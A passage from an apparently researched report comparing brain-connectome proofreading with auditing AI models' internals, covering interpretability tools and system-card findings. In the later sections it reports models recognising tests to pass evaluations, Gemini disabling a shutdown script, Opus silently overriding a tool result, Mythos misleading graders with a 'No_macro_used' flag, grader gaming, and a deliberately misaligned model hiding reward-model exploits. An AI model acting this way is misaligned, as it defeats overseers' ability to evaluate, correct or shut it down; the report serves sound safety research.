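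The researchers selected rules that seemed especially reliable. Human proofreaders agreed with 99% of the resulting cuts where one axon had merged with another, and with 95% where an axon had merged with a dendrite. The team then applied nearly 150,000 such cuts to the public map of the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. NEURD's suggestions also helped people separate objects containing several whole cells more than three times faster.

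Applying all the rules removes more errors but also more genuine connections. Celii and colleagues compared the result with careful manual proofreading of the axons of 122 excitatory nerve cells.

| | Before NEURD | After NEURD |
|---|---|---|
| True synapses | 3,636 | 2,216 |
| False synapses | 24,754 | 324 |
| Share that are true | 13% | 87% |

NEURD removed nearly all the false synapses, but also about 40% of the true ones. This trade-off suits many studies, because researchers can learn more from an incomplete sample of real connections than from a larger set that is mostly wrong. A study that needs every connection of a particular cell would still need human proofreaders.

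The errors were even more common among the connections that researchers most wanted to study. In the uncorrected map, more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory cells appeared to share four or more synapses. NEURD identified about 97% of these as merge errors. A merge can add a whole branch with all its synapses, so it easily creates what looks like a very strong connection, and real connections this strong are rare between excitatory cells.

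The 97% comes from NEURD's own rules, and people did not check each pair. Some of the rejected pairs may have been real, given how many true synapses the method removes. But the remaining connections still seemed useful for studying the brain. Among automatically corrected cells with recorded activity, the 11 pairs that shared at least four synapses responded to images more similarly than pairs with fewer synapses. The same pattern appeared in 12 pairs that people had proofread.

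If two fibres are wrongly joined end to end in a straight line, NEURD treats them as one unbranched segment and misses the error. It also can't extend an axon that stops too early.

### Can AI models make the same decisions?

A general AI model would be useful for proofreading because it could examine an unfamiliar kind of error without a programmer writing a rule for it. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models that can also read images and had no special training for the task. It showed them pictures of nerve cells' 3D shapes from three angles and asked whether two pieces belonged together, or whether one piece contained a merge error.

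In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, this time with electron microscope images and newer models. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers in both studies. Guessing would score 50%. Ranges cover results from mouse and fly. The two studies used different examples, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

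| Study | Who decided | Split errors | Merge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Trained students | 84–90% | 74–80% |
| Brown and colleagues | o4-mini, with its best prompt for each task | 75–79% | 62–63% |
| Brown and colleagues | Small image network trained for the task | 67–72% | 77–80% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, no examples | 63–73% | 57–68% |
| Li and colleagues | The same two models, four examples | 66–76% | 62–68% |

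OpenAI's o4-mini did fairly well on split errors, partly because the researchers studied its mistakes and added advice to the prompt. It had treated a large gap between two pieces as a sign that they didn't belong together, when missing slices often caused the gap. Merge errors were harder, even for people. Brown and colleagues also tried NEURD on merge errors, but it needs the cell body in view, which left only 14 usable examples, and it did not correctly identify the errors in any of them.

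Training on past proofreading made much more difference than using a newer general model. For *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 labelled decisions from maps of mouse, fly, human and zebrafish tissue. They trained a single vision model on the cells' shapes and the microscope images, and report that it reached human-level accuracy on both split and merge errors. Using images alone, their model scored 94.2% on split errors and 91.1% on merge errors. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three open language models on the same data and got very similar results.

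*ConnectomeBench2* describes the decisions as expert-labelled, but experts did not examine every example. It lists about 44% of the 401,170 examples in an earlier release of the dataset as automatically generated controls. One type is a junction in a cell that people had already proofread, and the dataset counts it as free of merge errors. If the proofreaders had missed an error there, a model that spotted it would be marked wrong.

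A more serious limitation is that the benchmark gives the model the locations to check. In a whole map, most places have no merge error. Suppose one junction in 100 has one, and a model is right 91% of the time whether or not there is an error. Among 10,000 junctions, it would find 91 of the 100 errors but also raise 891 false alarms, so somebody would still have to sort through about ten false alarms for every real error it found.

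The models also do worse on tissue unlike their training data. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained models only on mouse and fly tissue, then tested them on human and zebrafish tissue. The best conventional image network identified 86% of merge cases correctly in mice, but only 67% in humans. The best fine-tuned language model reached 77% in humans. That accuracy may still save time on a new species, but it is too low for the model to make changes unsupervised. *ConnectomeBench2* offers a partial remedy by measuring how far new data differ from the training data to predict where accuracy will fall. A team could then assign people to those areas.

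### Giving each nerve cell a barcode

Researchers can also make the tissue easier to trace. In barcoding, they deliver genes that make each nerve cell produce a random combination of marker proteins, which spread throughout the cell. They then swell the tissue so that a light microscope can distinguish thin fibres, and they image the proteins in several rounds. Every piece of a cell should show the same combination.

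With b proteins, each present in a random half of the cells,

chance that two cells have the same barcode = (½)ᵇ

For 20 proteins, the chance that two fibres share a barcode is about one in a million. If a fibre passes 1,000 others, the chance that any of them shares its barcode is about 0.1%. In practice, the proteins won't be spread so evenly, and the microscope will misread some of them.

Barcodes help with both kinds of error. Two pieces with matching barcodes probably belong together, even with a gap between them, and a fibre whose barcode changes partway along probably contains a merge. Barcodes also give proofreaders evidence that doesn't depend on the fibre's shape, which they otherwise lack when a membrane is faint or a slice is missing.

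Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, reported in 2025 that combining barcodes with shape made automatic tracing about eight times more accurate in a sample of mouse hippocampus. The improvement applied only to cells that had taken up the genes. A complete map would need nearly every cell to take them up, and nobody has yet shown this for a whole mouse brain.

### The work that remains

Proofreading time has fallen most for small, compact cells. We estimate from Eyewire II's median times that its first 25,000 cells took roughly 3.5 to 6 person-years. Ströh and colleagues think this is about 35% of the work needed for all 100,000 cells, which would bring the final average to 12 to 20 minutes per cell. The true average is probably higher, because medians don't reflect the extra time that the hardest cells take, but it could still be less than the roughly half an hour that a fly's nerve cell has taken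 since 2024.

Long axons in the mouse cortex still take far longer to proofread, at 40 hours or more per cell by Schons's estimate. The most promising recent result comes from an AI system that proposes ways to assemble fragments and checks whether the resulting shapes are plausible. In a sample of mouse cortex, it cut errors in axons about tenfold. Its developers estimate that it could make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed.

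At that speed, Schons's 40 hours per cell would fall to about half an hour. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years for a whole mouse brain would fall to about 1,200, still more than 20 times the labour of any fly map so far. If Schons's 40 hours per cell is more accurate than Wellcome's three, the total would be about 17,000 person-years. Automation may therefore have made a mouse connectome conceivable, but it would still take a great deal of human work.

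People are still needed for merges that look like a single smooth fibre, for unfamiliar tissue, and for cases where the software has no good candidate to propose. Some cases have no clear answer in the images, so more proofreading won't resolve them.

People also have to check the software's corrections, but this work need not grow with the map, because they can review a random sample. The sample's precision depends mainly on how many corrections they review. Reviewing 2,000 joins gives nearly the same margin of error whether the software made 200,000 joins or 20 million.

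However, a random sample measures only the average error rate, and NEURD's results show how misleading that average can be. If one join in 1,000 creates an apparently strong connection, a sample of 2,000 joins will contain about two such joins. Nearly all joins of this kind could be wrong without noticeably raising the overall error rate, so a team that plans to study strong connections has to sample those separately.

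## How far does the comparison with brain mapping hold?

Brain mappers and AI auditors both rely on software for most of the tracing, but their positions are otherwise very different. The auditor has the advantage in the first three rows of this table, and the brain mapper has it in the last three.

| | Brain mapping | AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | traced from images, with errors | stored exactly in the model's files |
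| Activity | some cells, for a short time | every value, on any input |
| Experiments | results vary between trials and animals | repeatable, on any part |
| Checking | a proofreader can look at the image | no image shows what a feature is |
| Reuse | one fly's map largely fits other flies | each model has its own features, unless shown otherwise |
| Units | nerve cells, each with a membrane | neurons or learned features, in dispute |

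### What an auditor gets for free

An auditor with access to a model can read its wiring from a file that contains no split or merge errors. At 2 bytes each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the space needed for the images of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

An auditor can also save every number a model computes on any text. By contrast, Schons reports that the best recordings of the worm capture only about half of its roughly 300 nerve cells, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still.

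The gap is just as wide for experiments. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate nerve cells in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They needed 113 worms to cover 23,433 pairs of cells, or 66% of the possible pairs. Responses to activating the same cell often varied across trials and animals, and sometimes switched from excitation to inhibition. An auditor, by contrast, can rerun a model on the same input with a single feature changed and attribute any difference to that change.

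Brain mappers also can't test a pathway in the brain where they traced it, because mapping destroys that brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say datasets with both the wiring and the neural activity of the same animal are exceptionally rare.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that these advantages leave auditors with fewer excuses for failing to explain a network. Neuroscientists who can't explain a result may blame a brain region they didn't record. Researchers who study artificial networks have all the data and still struggle to explain them, so missing data can't be the only obstacle.

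### Does a map carry over?

One fly's connectome is useful because other flies have similar wiring. The 2024 map largely matched the hemibrain, a map from a different fly, in its strong connections and the number of cells of each type. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore expect their map to be useful for studying any ordinary fly of the species. But male and female brains differ, and the main cells of the mushroom body, a structure flies need for learning smells, also differ between flies.

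AI auditors have one advantage over brain mappers because every running copy of a model has the same parameters, so an explanation of one copy applies to all of them. That explanation may not apply to the next model, which may have a different design, different training text and different random starting parameters.

In 2020, Olah's team at OpenAI proposed that similar features and circuits form in different models. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* lists this as one of three speculative claims on which the field was founded. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) offer some support for it in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained a tiny network to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, then trained another from a different random start. The connections the task required appeared in both networks, but the unwanted connections in one were unrelated to those in the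 other.

But the researchers had defined the features in this toy model themselves, so they knew which feature in one network corresponded to which in the other. An auditor of real models has to work out these correspondences first, and many transcoder features don't reappear even when researchers retrain the transcoder on the same model. An explanation of an old model can suggest what to look for in a new one, but the auditor has to test it again on the new model.

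Makers of a new fly map can therefore reuse most cell names but have to correct the wiring again. An auditor gets a new model's wiring without having to map it, but may not be able to reuse the labels from earlier models.

### A connectome of the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder has fixed connections between its features, which apply to every prompt. From these, researchers can estimate what they call a "connectome" of the replacement model. The fixed connection from a feature s to a later feature t is

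virtual weight(s→t) = (sum of s's decoders for the layers between s and t) · (encoder of t)

If the virtual weight is large and positive, s pushes t towards activating whenever s is active.

The researchers could read this map for arithmetic. They gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most connections among these features made sense. For example, features that promote an answer ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

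Elsewhere, the map was mostly hard to read. In the 18-layer model, a feature that promotes the names of games had strong connections to many features with no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to interference and attention.

Features interfere with each other because they all share the same running total, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. As a result, almost every feature has some connection to almost every later one. In Haiku, many of these connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they link were never active together. Such a connection can look important on the map without ever affecting an output.

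A brain mapper can concentrate on the few others that each nerve cell connects to, whereas an auditor has to work out which of a feature's millions of connections matter. The 2024 fly map has about 19 billion ordered pairs of nerve cells but only 54.5 million synapses, so at least 99.7% of the pairs have no recorded connection.

A feature's influence through attention heads changes with the prompt, so no single number can describe the connection.

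Researchers can remove some of the interference by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and this weighting hides the connection. An auditor could miss a mechanism like the one in which familiar names switch off Haiku's "can't answer" features.

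*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million weights when written out as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections usually outweigh its effect.

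The researchers removed the weights that had the least effect on the model's predictions. Removing 70% of the model's weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's loss at the end of training was about 3.33. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights.

An auditor could read only the most important weights. Turner and colleagues estimate from a random sample of 7,765 weights that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's parameter count. Reading them at one minute each would take about 67 person-years, and this model has only a single layer.

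Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would help much. They suspect that the same model would have far fewer important connections if researchers described it in different units, such as languages or parts of speech instead of single tokens. Brain mappers don't face this choice, because each nerve cell is already a separate unit, bounded by its membrane.

It is also unclear whether an auditor can safely ignore interference. Olah and colleagues think it probably matters less for alignment than the connections that training favoured, but they are not fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, an auditor assessing how well a model resists attack would need the connections that a cleaned-up map leaves out.

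### What the worm's wiring explained

Even a complete and readable map might not explain what a network does. Randi and colleagues experimentally tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts the effect of activating a nerve cell.

The wiring explained some of the cells' effects on each other. Directly connected cells were more likely to affect each other than cells further apart in the network. Responses also tended to be stronger in pairs for which a simulation based on the wiring predicted a strong response.

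Overall, though, the simulation's predictions were less accurate than using the average response for every pair. Many directly connected pairs showed no effect, while some pairs responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost no response. The fit improved when the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to match their measurements, but it was still poor.

Part of the reason is that nerve cells also release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can drift to cells the releasing cell doesn't touch. In mutant worms in which this kind of signalling is defective, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of these "wireless" connections and describes a dense network that the ordinary wiring diagram omits.

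Unlike a brain, an AI model has no chemical signals outside its wiring, so a complete list of its parameters leaves nothing out. But a map made of transcoder features is incomplete in the way a brain's wiring diagram is, because some of the model's computation passes through error nodes and changing attention patterns.

### What simulations of the fly predicted

The fly's map has led to better predictions. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 nerve cells. Each simulated cell adds up its inputs, weighted by the number of synapses, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers chose only one setting themselves, the strength per synapse, and took the rest from earlier measurements and predictions.

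In every run with the real wiring, activating the cells that sense sugar sent a signal to a motor cell that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths, so the result depended on the details of the map.

The researchers then predicted which of 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region would make the proboscis extend, and tested each type by activating it with light in living flies.

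| | Proboscis extended | Did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Simulation predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was right for 95% of the cell types, but predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 87%. The stronger evidence is that 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct. It also found 10 of the 14 cell types that had an effect.

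The simulation failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend. Phantom probably does this by inhibiting a cell that would otherwise hold back the response. In the simulation, every cell is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a silent cell changes nothing. AI auditors face a similar problem with attribution graphs, which leave out inactive features.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* combined the wiring of the fly's motion pathways with knowledge of their purpose. The map did not show how strong the synapses were or how individual cells behaved over time, so the researchers set these values by training the network to detect motion. The trained network correctly predicted that separate channels would respond to increases and decreases in light. It also predicted which direction of motion, if any,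 the fly's well-known motion-detecting cells would respond to.

In both projects, the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Schons adds that most of Shiu and colleagues' virtual brain stayed silent, and that the simulation did not fly, learn or socialise. An auditor who wants to know how a model performs a particular task is in a similar position to these teams, but one looking for an unknown fault has the map without knowing which function to look for.

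### The microprocessor test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to run old video games in a simulation.

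Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Most of the others seemed to matter for particular games, but they belong to simple parts, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. A careless researcher might still conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

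Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. The analyses found real patterns but did not reveal how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

AI auditors use similar methods when they switch off a feature or label it by the text that activates it. But they can avoid one of the study's main weaknesses. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. An auditor can come close to this by choosing prompts that all require the same skill, as Anthropic did with addition.

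NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that the study also left out a more promising approach. Researchers could control a transistor's inputs and watch its output, then do the same with small groups and with larger circuits such as adders. Together with the wiring diagram, this might reveal how the chip is organised. Auditors can run such experiments on a model, but the approach works only if the system divides into parts with separate jobs. The essay notes that nobody knows whether the brain divides this way, and the same is true of large language models.

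Lindsay proposes artificial networks as a better test than a chip, partly because they have more in common with brains and partly because nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. A researcher who already knows the answer may be guided by it without noticing and give the method too much credit. Lindsay would instead judge a method by whether its explanations correctly predict the results of new experiments.

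### Checking without a visible answer

A proofreader in brain mapping can usually see from an image whether two fragments belong to the same nerve cell. This allowed the Autoproof team to estimate its software's error rate from a sample of 2,000 joins. AI auditors have no comparable image to check when a feature's label is doubtful, so they have to rely on experiments.

Arithmetic is a partial exception, because researchers can plot when a feature is active across every sum in a chosen range. These plots revealed mistakes in labels that Ameisen and colleagues had based on examples of text. They had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so similar mistakes in the labels of refusal features would be much harder to find.

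An experiment can show that a feature affects an answer without proving that the feature's label is right. The "Donkey Kong transistor" would pass such a test, since removing it stops the game. To rule out a wrong label, the auditor has to think of other explanations and find cases where their predictions differ from the label's.

The main lesson from brain mapping for circuit auditing is that automation moves human work from tracing to checking. But proofreading times are a poor guide to how much work an audit would take, because an auditor can't expect to see the right answer. People spend about half an hour proofreading a fly's nerve cell, mostly finding connections that are visible in the images, while an auditor may need several experiments to decide whether a single label is correct.

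## How do developers inspect the internals of frontier models today?

Developers examine the internal activity of frontier models before some releases and after some incidents, but they seldom trace circuits. They mostly use tools that read what a model represents at a chosen point in a text. Two leading interpretability teams now prioritize this kind of work over trying to explain models fully.

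### Why two leading teams changed direction

Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a change in approach on December 1, 2025. They now start from a safety problem and pick a "proxy task", a test on current models whose result would show whether they are making progress on that problem.

The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. While the model ran, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activity that represents being tested, a technique called steering. The misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the effort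 the field had put into them.

DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. They judged their progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity, but they didn't know how much accuracy any real use required. They learned far more from tests with a clear outcome. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still consider autoencoders good for finding things nobody thought to look for.

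The team also recommends trying the easiest method first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they did not examine the model's internals.

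Anthropic announced a change in its interpretability team's research priorities on December 3, 2026. The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how those parts interact. Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason to use interpretability is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Lindsey points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic has more misbehaviour to explain, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context led it to act, and interpretability is a natural way to find out.

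Nanda, Smith and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious goals, such as full explanation, would succeed with time and investment. But according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

### The case for continuing

Some researchers still want to explain whole models, and Goodfire's work on neurons is the most visible recent attempt. One argument for this is that scientists can rarely predict which discoveries will be useful. A commenter on DeepMind's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years.

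Members of DeepMind's team disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they agree that some people should do it. They claim that curiosity already attracts more than enough researchers to it, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, warns that if researchers compare every internal method with cheaper methods that only look at behaviour, the work that survives will be whatever wins that comparison, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The warning is fair, particularly for auditing, because researchers can set up a proxy task only for a problem they have already thought of, and a tool that does well on such tasks may still miss a fault that nobody suspects. But the ambitious approach has not yet produced a complete account of any frontier model, so a developer checking a release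 this month has to use something else.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activity at one layer and one token position, as a list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which needs only the layers up to the one being studied, tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone.

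Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together by repeating these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its activity h at the chosen layer.
2. Have the verbalizer write a description of h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn the description into a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Calculate the error, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the squared distance between the two lists.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

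Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They ask Opus to imagine what a language model reading a passage would be "thinking about" when predicting the next word. This keeps the descriptions readable, but the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

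After this first stage, the descriptions typically account for 30–40% of the variation in the model's activity. After reinforcement learning, they account for 60–80%. The two models could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

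### What the tool found in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to investigate several kinds of odd behaviour. One was that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, Opus replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The tool's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

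They found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language, so they suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which gave them evidence that did not depend on the tool they had used to decide where to look.

In another investigation, which did involve a circuit, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the point where Opus gave the answer, so the researchers doubted that Opus had planned to deceive.

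They checked this account with an attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder features. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while Opus read the problem. When Opus produced its final answer, it attended to both results, but more strongly to its own. The graph supported the proposed mechanism, which the descriptions alone could not have done. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a general workflow of using descriptions to form hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to test them.

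The researchers also used the tool to find that Opus sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning it. To measure how often, they took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript if even one of the tool's descriptions clearly referred to being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this condition. On seven of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in its text.

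Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports figures of 16% for a test of whether Opus takes destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Figures also generally fell when researchers rewrote test prompts to seem more realistic, as expected if the tool measures something real.

These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't estimate how often Opus recognises a test. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would tend to raise them. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than checks of the written reasoning did, partly because the 50 tokens it checked, out of several thousand, often missed the relevant passage.

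### Finding a planted motive

To test whether the tool helps with a whole audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included made-up documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

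An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind these quirks. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder but without the training data, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual quirks, such as the one about chocolate, but not what connected them.

Despite the improvement, an auditor would still fail at least 85% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 72–80% chance of at least one success, but someone would then have to work out which reports were right. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the made-up documents, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

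The choice of layer also made the test easier than a real audit. The researchers trained the autoencoder just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the model picked up specific biases but not the idea that linked them. An auditor looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to choose.

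### Where the descriptions go wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims.

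An auditor can catch the verbalizer's false claims about the text by reading the text, but can't check its claims about the model's intentions this way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the model's activity does not contain. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm findings by other means.

Interventions offer some reassurance. In one experiment, Opus was asked to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Opus's activity at one token, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference to Opus's activity at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. However,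 the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The tool may also miss things the model can't put into words, such as a hidden trigger that other internal methods could detect. And a description covers what the model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a variant that would describe what happens between two layers, but this work is at an early stage.

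Compute limits how much text an auditor can cover. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 H100 hours. Using the tool also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for every token it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

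Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, fully describing a 10,000-token transcript would cost about $200. Describing just 50 tokens would cost about $1 per transcript, or around $480 million for the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic presumably pays less than its customers, but the difference is unlikely to make reading everything practical.

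### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which needs less compute than the autoencoder, lists concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to produce one fixed table for each layer. An auditor can apply that table to new activity with a single matrix multiplication, whereas the autoencoder has to generate hundreds of words.

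Averaging also causes the method's main weakness, because some positions add a lot of noise. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activity, calculates a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In Anthropic's tests, it was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

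The July 2026 paper that introduced the lens also suggests a limit. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread's summary, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. A tool that finds these representations could leave most of the automatic processing unexamined.

### What system cards report

Developers describe their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's cards now include results from methods that inspect a model's internals, and the company has changed how it chooses which cases to inspect. In the Opus 4.6 audit, automated tests first found odd behaviour, such as the ignored tool result, and researchers then looked inside the model to explain it.

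For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, reports that Anthropic then used gradients to estimate which features had affected the model's behaviour. These included features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The method ranks features by influence but does not trace the paths between them.

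The same audit also used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in text. In one training task, Anthropic had told Mythos Preview not to use macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The autoencoders described this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

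Later audits applied internal methods to whole categories of transcripts. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes one such audit of coding tasks where the model had a high risk of gaming its grader. In about 24% of those training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that the model represented itself as being graded. In 6%, the model actively exploited this. The signs almost never appeared in its text.

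The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 goes further. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. A judge then scored each one from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 6 or more means that the state appeared to influence a specific choice or action. For awareness of being tested, the share of transcripts with such a score has risen:

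| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Reviewing every transcript is a big improvement on picking interesting ones, at least for the situations the audit covers. But each score still depends on how a judge interprets the evidence. The scoring rules that cheema quotes do not require anyone to trace the pathway from the internal state to the choice, or to change the state and see whether the choice changes.

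cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. It could make the model more careful, less careful or neither, depending on the test. Anthropic addressed this question for Sonnet 4.5, when it weakened the representation of being tested and watched the misalignment rate rise from 0% to 8%. Readers of the new card would need a similar figure to judge how far to trust the other results.

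The clearest use of a traced circuit in these audits is therefore the attribution graph for Opus 4.6's arithmetic answer, which covered a single response. OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, as Lindsey describes them, are about how well its written reasoning can be monitored. Google DeepMind's Gemini investigation also relied on written reasoning. Relying on written reasoning is sensible while it remains informative, but OpenAI's results suggest it is becoming less informative.

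Investigations of real incidents also begin with behaviour. To find the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Internal tools can help explain such an incident only after someone has found it.

### How much time there is

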